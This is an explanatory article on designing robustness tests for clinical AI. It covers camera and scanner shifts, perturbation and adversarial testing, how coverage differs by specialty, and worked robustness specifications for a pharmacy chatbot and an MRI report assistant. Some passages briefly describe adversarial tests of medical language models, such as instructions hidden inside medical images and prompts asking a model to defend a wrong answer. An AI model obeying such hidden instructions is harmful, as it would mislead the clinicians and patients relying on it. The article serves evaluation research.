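# Designing realistic robustness tests for clinical AI around the priorities of each medical specialty

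## What does it mean to test whether a clinical AI system is robust?

Clinical AI systems are programs that take in medical data, such as a scan, blood results or a patient's written message, and return something a clinician or patient can act on, such as a diagnosis, risk score, draft report or piece of advice. Developers train most of them by adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs match known answers on a large collection of examples. A good score on those examples, or on others from the same source, is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a hospital with different equipment and patients. Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those it was developed on. A robustness test changes the inputs or the setting and measures the effect on the output.

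*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 records and found eight separate uses of the term "robustness", including robustness to noisy inputs, missing data, wrong labels in the training set, new hospitals and deliberate attack. A system can be robust in one of these senses and fragile in another, so calling a model "robust" means little without specifying which change it withstood and on which task.

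### One model, two cameras

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, is a leading cause of preventable blindness. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye with a fundus camera, and AI can read the photographs. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, used a Brazilian collection of these photographs from 8,524 patients. About 65% of the images came from a Canon camera and the rest from a Nikon. Tang trained classifiers only on Canon images, then tested them without further adjustment on the Nikon images and on Canon images left out of training.

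The camera made almost no difference to the simplest task, detecting whether retinopathy was present. The AUROC was 0.940 on Canon images and 0.946 on Nikon images. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For staging, or judging how far the disease has advanced, agreement with specialists fell from 0.692 to 0.527 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For spotting haemorrhages, the AUROC fell from 0.804 to 0.569, not far above guessing, though the uncertainty around the second figure is wide (0.451 to 0.716).

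Tang's headline figure for each task comes from the classifier that did best on Canon data. For staging, another type of classifier scored slightly lower on Canon images (0.662) but rose to 0.716 on Nikon images, so choosing between the two on Canon performance would have meant picking the one whose score fell on Nikon.

The difference between the two sets of photographs is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines a shift as a difference in the joint probability distribution P(*x*, *y*) between the two settings, where *x* is the input and *y* is the correct answer. A shift can occur because the same disease looks different, as with a new camera, because the disease is more or less common, or because the specialists who supply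 the "correct" answers grade by different rules. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a review of AI for retinopathy screening, finds all three among the field's datasets.

A shift's degradation mechanism is its real-world cause, which is not always the obvious one. In Tang's data, specialists judged 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon images. Some of the fall in performance may therefore come from poor photographs rather than the Nikon's optics or processing, but the dataset can't be used to separate the two. By contrast, the retinal system in *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* performed uniformly across several cameras.

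Distribution shift is normal in medicine. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets in pairs and found that, depending on the pair, between 37% and 60% of the 48 variables that change during a patient's stay differed markedly. Because some shift is always present, a robustness test has to identify the shifts that harm performance on a particular task.

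### New data, and old data altered on purpose

The most direct check is external validation, which means testing a model on data from hospitals, devices or periods that its developers did not use. The results are often unexpected. In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) ran 21 algorithms on photographs of 156 patients taken with one handheld camera. The providers had already trained and validated every algorithm, and eight carried a European CE mark. Agreement with specialists on who needed referral ranged from 49.4% to 92.3%. For this reason, Hekler and Buettner (2026) call validation across several sites the gold standard in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*.

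External validation is less useful for explaining why a system failed, because many things differ between hospitals at once. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, scores dropped between institutions. Malignant masses made up 27 of 103 cases at Emory University, 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's. Any of these differences might have contributed to the drop.

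A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change to a test input. The tester takes a case the model has already answered, changes one thing, and runs it again. If the answer changes, the alteration is the likely cause, provided the model gives the same answer when it receives an identical input twice. Language models often do not. A perturbation that degrades an image or signal is called a corruption. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a typical set of seven types of corruption, such as random noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity.

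Most perturbation tests depend on the change being label-preserving, meaning that the correct clinical answer stays the same. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* includes this condition in its definition of robustness, which is preserving diagnostic performance under variations that do not alter the underlying pathology. Testers can easily break this condition by accident. Slightly darkening a retinal photograph does not change what a specialist would say about it. But if the tester crops out the corner containing the only haemorrhage, the patient still has the haemorrhage but no reader could find it in the image, so the correct output is now that the image is inadequate and another should be taken.

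Foundation models make testing harder. Developers train these large models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. The language models behind medical chatbots are a familiar example. Tang's classifiers all used a foundation model called RETFound-Green, which was trained on 75,000 retinal photographs. Hekler and Buettner explain that one difficulty is that the biggest models' training data may already contain the exam questions and guidelines that evaluators use, so a high score may reflect memory. They add that a model validated for one task will also produce answers outside it, in the same confident language and with no sign that it is untested there.

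### Accidents and attacks, averages and worst cases

Natural robustness is resistance to ordinary variation, such as a different scanner or a typing error, while adversarial robustness is resistance to manipulation meant to make a model fail. In the usual adversarial test on images, an algorithm searches for the pattern of tiny pixel changes that most harms the model's performance, within a set size limit. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) limited the changes to four steps on a 255-step brightness scale, which a viewer would hardly notice. It scored the same models separately on images with altered contrast, blur and compression, because a feature that is fragile under attack is not necessarily fragile under other shifts.

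Natural changes to a model's input can overlap with deliberate attacks. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, note that carelessly cropping an image or deleting text can alter a model's behaviour much as an attack would. It is more reliable to classify tests by whether the tester chooses changes that happen in clinics or searches for any change that makes the model fail. A chatbot open to the public needs both kinds of test. A model that reads scans inside a hospital network is more likely to receive images from a new scanner than to be attacked.

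Average-case robustness is a model's performance averaged over all the conditions in a test, and worst-case robustness is its performance under the least favourable condition. If a model answers five rewordings of one patient's question and gets four right, its average accuracy is 80%, but its worst-case result is a wrong answer. The same distinction applies across patients, where worst-group performance is the model's performance in the group or condition where it does worst.

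The gap between the two can be large without showing in a summary score. In a hypothetical example, a clinic sees 1,000 patients, and one in ten has a photograph from an older camera.

| Invented example | Patients | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual camera | 900 | 850 | 94.4% |
| Older camera | 100 | 70 | 70.0% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 920 | 92.0% |

The overall accuracy of 92% hides the fact that the tenth of patients photographed with the older camera account for 30 of the 80 errors. Bringing accuracy on the older camera up to that of the other photographs would raise the overall figure by only 2.4 points. In a second clinic where half the photographs came from the older camera, the same model would be about 82% accurate. Even splitting the results by camera may not be enough if the test set is small. With 200 patients, only 20 would have been photographed with the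 older camera, and 14 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 46% to 88%. An evaluator who wants to measure accuracy on the older camera has to collect enough cases from it.

### Robust to what? The answer varies by specialty

Xian and colleagues list many varieties of robustness. Five of them look quite different from one specialty to the next.

A model has group robustness if it performs consistently across different kinds of patient. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. The model, trained on healthy eyes, mistook a disease-related detachment for part of the choroid in eyes with age-related macular degeneration.

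Vendor robustness means that a system performs consistently across equipment manufacturers and their ways of acquiring data. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography system on 115,973 British screening cases from 2015 and 2016. Results were essentially consistent across three manufacturers, but within one of them, Hologic, the system flagged 10.9% of women for recall on a newer machine and 6.3% on an older one. The newer machine supplied only about 4% of cases, so the difference was not visible in the overall rate of 6.5% or in a comparison by manufacturer.

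Longitudinal robustness is stable performance over time. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to score more than five million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of high-risk patients who had such an event fell from 18.3% for scores from 2016 to 14.3% for scores from 2020. Over the same years, the share of all patients who had one fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. That decline alone would have lowered the share among high-risk patients to about 15%, even if the algorithm's detection and false-alarm rates had not changed.

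Prevalence-shift robustness means that performance holds when a disease is more or less common than in the development data. In another invented example, a detector catches 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of normal images. If half the images show cancer, nine alarms in ten are right. With one cancer image to every 100 normal ones, about one alarm in twelve is right. Endoscopists who monitor Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer, work with ratios like the second. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) scored detectors from 11 teams at the 1-to-100 ratio. Several separated early cancers from normal tissue well overall, but for most of them the share of correct alarms remained low.

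Knowledge robustness is whether a model's medical knowledge stays reliable when facts change or when the names and relations in the input change. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 language models an old recommendation together with evidence from the revised guideline. In October 2026 the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. A single word can also mislead models. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drug names with real endings, such as "dimicillin", and found that the ending alone made language models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, more likely to treat the drug as real.

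### Generic tests and real clinics

A breast-screening service needs to know how the model of imaging machine affects its AI, an endoscopy unit needs to know how well its AI handles rare cancers, and a pharmacy needs to know how its chatbot responds to questions about drugs that do not exist. A generic test applies the same noise, blur or character swaps to every task, so it may check changes that never occur in a given clinic and omit some that occur every day.

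Tang's cameras show how that could happen. The Nikon and Canon images were about equally likely to be out of focus (2.9% and 3.6%) or to contain artefacts (0.35% for both), and poor illumination was rare in each. But specialists judged the field of view inadequate in 15.8% of Nikon images and only 4.8% of Canon images. The seven corruptions in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* cover noise, optical distortion, illumination and compression, but not bad framing. A retinal model could therefore pass all seven tests without being tested on the largest measured difference in image quality between the two cameras. Tang's data cannot establish whether framing also explains the lost accuracy.

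Adversarial tests search for inputs within a set mathematical distance of the original, such as a number of edited characters or a total change in pixel values. Xian and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the resulting examples resemble anything in practice. The search can produce bizarre inputs even within a small distance, and it can miss ordinary changes, such as a different scanner, that fall far outside that distance.

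Generic corruptions still have some value as tests. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared artificial and real degradations on non-medical images. Average performance under the two correlated strongly, but the correlation was weak for some individual types, including brightness and fog. Tests with artificial corruptions may therefore indicate fairly well which of two models is more robust overall, but they may not reliably predict whether either can handle a particular fault. Hekler and Buettner accept such tests as a starting point when data from other hospitals are unavailable. Deciding what else to test requires knowledge of the clinic, so Xian and colleagues propose a written specification for each clinical task.

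## What do today's robustness tests of medical AI cover, and what do they miss?

Xian and colleagues based their proposal partly on an audit of the robustness tests that developers had described for more than 50 biomedical foundation models, most of them published in 2023 and 2024. For 31.4% of the models, developers described no such tests. The most common evidence, offered for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets. Developers had tested 9.8% of the models on data from external sites, 5.9% on shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data. The percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would mean that only five had been tested on data from an external site.

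According to the audit's online notes, *Companion repo for robustness specification in biomedical foundation models (BFMs)*, the team searched GitHub repositories, review papers and the web for models, then hand-picked about 50 that they considered representative. The notes also contain an earlier count in which 16% of models had been tested on artificially shifted data, including synthetic data. The published version counts synthetic data separately, and the two categories add up to less than 10%. The share of models with no test changed little from the 32% in the notes, so it is probably the safest number to quote. However, it is based on what developers reported, and some may have run tests that they never published.

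### Why similar scores on several datasets are weak evidence

Xian and colleagues object that it is usually unclear how the datasets are related. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on three collections of chest X-rays. If all three came from the same make of scanner, the matching scores are no evidence of how the model performs on any other make. If the collections differ in a dozen ways, the scores may match by chance because one difference made the task easier and another made it harder. A more basic problem, described in the online notes, is that this category included public datasets that developers had also used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a foundation model to a task.

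*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, a 2026 review, found that 75.8% of brain-imaging studies reported external validation. But many of them used data from institutions in similar locations, or images processed in similar ways, so the external data may have varied less than scans do in ordinary practice.

In pathology, good test scores could hide a model's reliance on which hospital an image came from. A pathology foundation model turns each tissue image into a list of numbers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined each image's 50 nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar numbers, and compared the influence of cancer type with that of the hospital. Cancer type had the stronger influence in only one of the models tested, Virchow2. If one hospital supplied most of the examples of a particular cancer, a classifier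 built on these numbers could score well partly by recognising the hospital, and it would go on scoring well on any dataset with the same imbalance.

One modest remedy is for researchers to state which kind of validation they did. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) distinguishes between testing on a held-out part of one dataset, another edition of the same public collection, a different public dataset, and patients from several institutions. Only 18.8% of the studies it covered included any external validation, and none tested robustness to noise or domain shift.

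### What each specialty tests for

Balendran and colleagues reviewed only papers that already dealt with robustness, so their review shows which kinds of robustness researchers in each field worry about, but not how many medical AI studies ignore the subject. From 8,585 records, found mainly through database searches in March 2023, they kept 274 and extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept. A paper that tried several models on several diseases therefore counts more than once.

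Altered inputs, such as noisy or blurred images, made up 27% of the combinations, and external data or domain shift 21%. Missing data accounted for only 4%. Another 27% mostly concerned choices made while building a model, such as feature selection or training parameters. Those choices matter to developers, but they don't directly address what happens when a clinic buys a new scanner.

The supplement to the review breaks the counts down by specialty. The table gives seven of the specialties and four of the eight concepts.

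| Specialty | All combinations | Altered inputs | Missing data | External data or domain shift | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonology | 86 | 17 | 2 | 18 | 13 |
| Neurology | 73 | 29 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Dermatology | 33 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Intensive care | 32 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| Ophthalmology | 29 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Cardiology | 23 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Haematology | 21 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

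Balendran and colleagues found that 13 of the 32 combinations in intensive care concerned external data or domain shift, compared with two of 23 in cardiology and none of 21 in haematology. None of the 73 combinations in neurology concerned missing data.

Some of this follows from the type of data. Researchers mostly study missing values in tables of clinical measurements, where gaps are easy to see, and adversarial attacks on images, where changes are easy to hide. The review found only one study that attacked clinical notes. Dermatology and ophthalmology, which rely heavily on images, together had 13 combinations on attacks and none on missing data. Yet dermatologists surely receive photographs of moles without the patient's age or history more often than photographs doctored by an attacker.

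Nearly half of all the combinations came from pulmonology, neurology and gynaecology (which in this review includes breast cancer). Balendran and colleagues attribute this to easily obtained public datasets, such as a collection of 108,948 chest X-rays. The amount of testing in a specialty is therefore a poor guide to how fragile its models are.

The review itself has limitations. Its search relied on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so it could have missed papers that used "stability" or "reliability" instead. One reviewer did most of the screening, and colleagues checked 15% of the exclusions. Several cells in the table contain so few papers that a few more would change what they show. The search also predates nearly all medical work on foundation models, and when the reviewers looked again in October 2024, they found only two eligible studies of these models.

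More recent reviews suggest that this unevenness persists. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) covered 169 studies, of which 21 (12%) used data from another place or an independent group of patients. None tested a model separately on patients from a later period, a strange omission for a disease that develops over years. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026), two of 61 studies (3%) had external validation. Both percentages are far below the 75.8% for brain imaging, but the reviews chose their studies by different rules, so they can't be used to rank the specialties.

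### Language models, tested with prompts that clinicians would not write

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether robustness tests resemble clinical work, since a field could learn little about its clinics from tests that don't. The team searched five databases and two preprint servers for studies published between January 2023 and September 2025 that tested the robustness of language models on medical decisions. Two physicians independently screened the results and coded the 33 studies that qualified. They mainly judged whether a practising clinician could plausibly give a model the question or task during routine work. A task could still count as plausible if its information was wrong or incomplete, since real notes often are.

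By that standard, 11 of the 33 studies used plausible tests, 19 used implausible ones, and three used both. In 15 of those 19, the problem was deceptive intent, as when a tester asks the model to explain why a wrong exam answer is right, or hides instructions in a medical image. Most of the others presented information in a form that no clinic uses, for example by replacing important medical terms with a "[MASK]" marker.

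Few of the studies also focused on a single specialty. Chang and colleagues classed 24 of them as "mixed medical". Of the other nine, three were in radiology, two in psychiatry, and one each in neurosurgery, dentistry, gastroenterology and ophthalmology. This count may slightly understate the number of specialty studies, because the mixed group includes one on psychiatric assessment and another on mental health questions. Even so, only one study covered the questions reflux patients ask, and none was devoted to cardiology.

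Nearly all the studies tested the response to a single prompt, whereas a diagnosis usually develops over several exchanges as results come in and the clinician reconsiders. Xian and colleagues noticed a related gap in robustness evaluations, which had not yet included the uncertainty that doctors often face.

### Why a clinician on the team was not enough

Involving clinicians may help somewhat, but the 33 studies suggest that it isn't enough. Of the 19 studies that had an expert whose field matched the task, only eight were plausible, compared with three of the other 14. With numbers this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

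Nine of the studies with a matched expert were wholly implausible, even though the expert helped design eight of them. Chang and colleagues suspect that "involvement" can mean anything from giving advice or grading answers to shaping the whole study, including its first question and final interpretation. They think shaping the whole study is the most likely to produce clinically valid tests, but that it is uncommon.

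The purpose of a study probably matters as much. If a team wants to learn whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, a radiologist can make sure that the scans are genuine and the findings correct, but the scenario still involves an attacker. To get a realistic scenario, researchers have to ask clinicians much earlier what goes wrong with the information they handle day to day.

These classifications depend on the judgement of two physicians, and some are debatable. The physicians coded a 2024 study by Safrai, on whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice, as implausible because of deceptive intent, although patients do make small talk. They gave the same code to a 2025 study by Vishwanath on how easily medical models are distracted. But they accepted a study of cancer patients' questions that contain false assumptions, presumably because patients hold such beliefs sincerely,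 even though the tester knows the assumption is false in that case too. Moving the two distraction studies into the plausible group would raise its total from 11 to 13, which is still a minority. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on those two decisions, but the figure of one in three is only approximate.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their coding is subjective, that a single yes, no or mixed label for a whole study is crude, and that their team, mostly medical professionals, may have been less attuned to computer science methods. More than half of the studies were preprints at the time of the search. The survey excluded tools that only summarise information, so it does not cover tests of AI that drafts discharge summaries. It assessed how the tests were designed but did not pool their results, so it does not estimate how robust any model is.

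### The case for unrealistic tests

The two-thirds of these studies that used adversarial tests were still worthwhile. Chang and colleagues call such tests essential for finding technical weaknesses. They object that the tests don't measure how a model will do in routine use, which is what a hospital wants to know.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults that arise in use, and separately to withstand outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities, as Xian and colleagues point out. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on how to assess robustness under the Act, compares two medical image classifiers that were tested for different risks, with tests that could not have replaced each other. One team attacked its model with six algorithms, each at three strengths. The other expected its chest X-ray model to be used on a different population, so it tested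 the model on a dataset with a different distribution.

Tests on ordinary cases can also miss rare but dangerous errors. If a chatbot makes no dangerous error in 300 realistic conversations, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean around 1,000 dangerous errors a year in a service with 100,000 conversations. Deliberately trying to make the model fail may reveal such errors much sooner than running another 300 ordinary conversations. This is one reason to take worst-case results seriously when the stakes are high. Xian and colleagues recommend them for high-risk settings because they set a lower bound on performance, though the bound holds only for the conditions the testers searched.

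Stress tests can also reveal differences between models that ordinary exams miss. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) ran five stress tests, including withholding part of the input, changing the question format and swapping images. Models with similar leaderboard scores were affected very differently by these tests. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) starts from exam questions that a model already answered correctly and uses adversarial tests to check whether its knowledge holds up. It appears to be the published form of a preprint that Chang and colleagues coded as implausible. It matters little that no doctor would phrase the question that way if the aim is to learn whether a high exam score reflects reasoning or pattern matching.

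Unrealistic tests can mislead when they are used to predict performance in a clinic. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur among real patients. A model can also pass generic tests and then do badly when real conditions change, as *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found with scanners. The researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and measured how performance changed on X-rays from another. They then checked how well two kinds of artificial test predicted that change. One kind made the usual adjustments to brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur. The other used a generative model to redraw each X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy.

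Performance fell substantially when the new images came from a Philips scanner and improved when they came from the other make, IDC. The usual adjustments consistently underestimated the fall and failed to show the improvement. Across all the classifiers, the change predicted by the redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change, where 1 would be a perfect match. For sharpness, the best of the usual adjustments, the correlation was 0.30, which is weaker than the overall correlation on non-medical images.

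The realistic method worked less well on mammograms, where the correlation dropped to 0.69 and the redrawn images badly underestimated the loss in performance for one of three scanners. The generative model also needs existing images from the target scanner, so a hospital can't use it to prepare for a scanner that nobody has used yet. Stammel and colleagues gave no significance tests because their 18 chest X-ray comparisons shared data and model designs and so were not independent.

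Their results are evidence against using generic tests to predict how a model will handle a new scanner, but they have no bearing on whether a hospital should check its models for hidden instructions. Chang and colleagues want evaluators to use both adversarial and clinically plausible tests, and to make clear which is which. Clinically plausible tests are much scarcer, particularly those with incomplete patient data, ambiguous questions, or requests a model should recognise as beyond its competence.

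## What should a robustness specification for one clinical task contain?

A robustness specification lists the conditions under which a system must keep performing one clinical task. Xian and colleagues took the idea from software engineering, where teams run the most important tests first to make the most of limited testing time. Each entry, called a priority, is a scenario that people expect in use and that matters to the task. Each priority is based on a degradation mechanism and the performance measure that must hold up when the resulting shift occurs.

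For an AI that drafts reports on brain scans, "patients move in the scanner" is a mechanism, and "the share of tumours it misses" is a measure. A developer who promises only that the system is "robust to motion" has left out the measure. The system might still produce fluent, well-organised reports from blurred scans while missing more tumours.

UCSF, the team's university, summarised the method in *New Research Calls for Stronger Safety Tests in Biomedical AI* (2025) as identifying the most critical failure scenarios for a task, designing tests that simulate them, and standardising the results so that regulators can use them. Xian and colleagues suggest making the test cases by altering existing material, such as a case report. Testers don't have to work out why the model fails, which would take substantial resources for every kind of user and would often be impossible for a hospital that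 can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs.

The specification should use a measure that suits the task. Hekler and Buettner complain that researchers use popular measures such as accuracy or AUROC whatever the problem. They recommend the Metrics Reloaded framework, in which researchers first record the features of their task, data and model output that bear on the choice. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) warns against convenient proxies. If a model treats past healthcare use as a sign of how ill people are, it will underestimate the needs of those who struggle to get care, and a specification that required steady performance on that measure would preserve the error.

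Even a well-chosen measure covers only the model's output. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) gives the example of a technically correct recommendation that still causes harm because the threshold used to make it produces more referrals than a clinic can handle.

### Small changes and realistic changes

Xian and colleagues contrast priorities with the distance limits used in adversarial tests. For text, the usual distance is edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" multiplies the dose by ten but takes only one edit, far fewer than changing "my head hurts" to "I've got a headache", which leaves the complaint the same.

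Euclidean distance is the usual measure of how much an image has been altered. It is √(Σ(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²), where *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered one, and the sum runs over all the pixels. Suppose a scan measures 256 by 256 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels gives a distance of 10 × 256 = 2,560, though a radiologist would read the scan in the same way. Painting over a 5-by-5-pixel lesion, which changes each of its pixels by 200 levels, gives a distance of only 1,000. A test that allowed distances up to 1,500 would therefore include the erased lesion and exclude the harmless brightening.

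These tests do offer precision. For some models, mathematical methods can prove that no change within the limit, realistic or not, will alter the answer.

Another family of tests starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Both the disease and the scanner affect how a scan looks, so a tester might change the scanner while holding the disease fixed. If the graph is right, any change in the model's answer is due to the scanner. Xian and colleagues object that many tasks have no such graph available. They add that the guarantees in both frameworks generally depend on mathematical limits, such as infinite data, and may not hold at a particular hospital.

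A well-defined intervention can also be unrealistic. Chang and colleagues coded one study as implausible because it changed a basic attribute of the patient, as when a tester swaps the gender in a case description. They would have accepted the same change if it had been presented as a correction to the patient's record.

The approaches overlap, since a typing error is both a small edit and an everyday event. Xian and colleagues would test typos and distracting medical details before random strings of characters, and scanner artefacts or unusually shaped organs before arbitrary pixel noise. Realistic tests aren't always easier to pass. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*, a 2026 study of 11 models used in biological research, found that changes often too subtle for current instruments to detect could cause severe errors.

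Medical knowledge helps in designing a perturbation, but whether the perturbation preserves the correct label depends on the task. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tested models that sort research papers by study design. The researchers used a medical vocabulary to replace drugs, diseases and body parts with others of the same type. The correct label stays the same because a randomised trial is still a randomised trial if the drug changes. But changing the drug in a question to a pharmacist would usually change the correct answer.

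### The pharmacy chatbot and the MRI assistant

Xian and colleagues wrote two example specifications, one for a chatbot that advises on over-the-counter medicines and can generate a medication request, and one for an assistant that drafts reports from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. They say that both specifications mix domain-specific and general items but classify only a few of them, so the division below is partly a matter of judgement.

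| | Pharmacy chatbot | MRI report assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the domain | Drug vocabulary and major brands; doses and combinations; interactions and patient history; stock and provider preference; limits on prescribing; non-existent drugs | Scanners from the four leading makers; scan settings, contrast, cropping and resolution; common artefacts; major organs and body sections; specialist vocabulary; spatial relations in the body; the order in which signs of disease appear |
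| General | Conversations of up to 12 turns; partly missing patient information; paraphrases and typos; off-topic requests | Conversations of up to 15 turns, with up to five images; paraphrases and typos; off-topic requests and non-MRI images |

The lists are a good starting point, but they are less complete than the definition behind them. No item includes a measure, and several, such as specialist vocabulary and spatial relations, are abilities the system needs rather than shifts it might encounter. To test robustness for those items, someone has to name what changes. A test of spatial relations could use a patient whose organs are mirrored from left to right, a rare condition that might lead an assistant to report the wrong side.

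The specification should also define general items, such as paraphrases and typos, precisely. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) tested these two separately on four language models, all since superseded, using the F1 score, which rewards answers that are complete and free of wrong material and has a maximum of 1. On questions about drug labels, typos changed none of the scores, while paraphrasing lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 from 0.91 to 0.825. On questions about clinical trials, typos lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.57 to 0.51. These results come from a subset of the questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a single pass mark for both would combine two different problems, and a result from drug labels may not hold for another kind of text.

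### Two items written out as tests

The item on drug interactions and patient history could become a test about ibuprofen, a common painkiller, and warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The item on imaging artefacts could become a test of motion artefacts.

| | Chatbot: drug interaction | MRI assistant: motion |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation mechanism | Patients mention other medicines late, by brand name or with a misspelling | Patients move during the scan |
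| Inputs | 300 fictional patients on warfarin who ask for ibuprofen, each in four versions | 300 brain scans with known findings, each with three strengths of simulated motion |
| Expected behaviour | Make no request for ibuprofen, explain the bleeding risk and refer the patient to a pharmacist | Report the known findings if the scan is still readable; otherwise state that its quality is too low |
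| Measure | Share of patients for whom the chatbot requests ibuprofen, in the worst version | Share of findings missed on readable scans, compared with the originals; share of unreadable scans that still receive a full report |

In the four versions of the chatbot test, the patient names warfarin in the opening message, mentions it only in the tenth, calls it by the brand name Coumadin, or types "warfrin". The correct response is the same in all four. The test also needs 300 similar patients who don't take warfarin and can safely have ibuprofen. Without them, a chatbot that refused ibuprofen to everyone would get a perfect score.

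In the MRI test, simulated motion can be strong enough to hide the finding, and the change is then no longer label-preserving. Radiologists therefore have to judge which altered scans are still readable, ideally before anyone sees what the assistant wrote.

### When the right behaviour is to decline

Both examples include situations in which the system should decline the task, but some of the wording is too loose to test. The chatbot "will refuse" requests for prescription drugs, which is easy to test. But it "may refuse" if a patient won't give enough information, and the MRI assistant "may refuse" if image quality is too low or the image doesn't resemble human anatomy. A tester can't mark a response right or wrong if the specification only says the system "may" refuse. The specification would have to say, for instance, that the chatbot can explain how paracetamol works to someone who won't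 give their age, but must not generate a request for the drug.

The form of the missing information also matters. Chang and colleagues consider a gap plausible if the record describes a detail as unknown, unavailable or not documented, but not if a tester has masked it.

Xian and colleagues do not specify how the chatbot should respond to off-topic requests or non-existent drugs. With non-existent drugs, two of the chatbot's priorities conflict, because it has to tolerate typos but also notice when a drug does not exist. A patient who types an unfamiliar name might have misspelled a real medicine or be asking about an invented one. The safest response is probably to ask which medicine the patient means, but a test that accepted only an answer or a refusal would count that as a failure.

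Another useful case is a mismatch between the image and the question. Xian and colleagues suggest showing a model a chest X-ray and asking it to diagnose a knee injury, to see whether it acknowledges that the relevant information is missing. Specialists can supply less obvious cases. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) lists situations in which uncertain AI could put patients at greater risk, including unusual anatomy, changes left by surgery, and tumours that overlap heavily with organs the radiation should spare.

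When a system declines to answer, someone else has to do the work. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's outputs into zones where the model meets a preset reliability level and a "Gray Zone" where a human must review the case, then measures the size of the Gray Zone. A specification could use two similar measures, how often the system answers when it should decline and how often it declines when it could have answered.

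### A comparison with automated driving

Engineers who build automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the vehicle to drive itself. *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (2023) describes stating these conditions clearly as key to safety, because users and testers then know where and when the system should work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in snow.

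Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the idea to AI in general, with human health as one of the domains. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess them all, so assessors should assess each intended use separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. In Khlaaf's method, assessors work through categories such as users, data and protected characteristics, and look for hazards where these interact. For example, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data represent some groups poorly is more likely to miss a cancer on darker skin.

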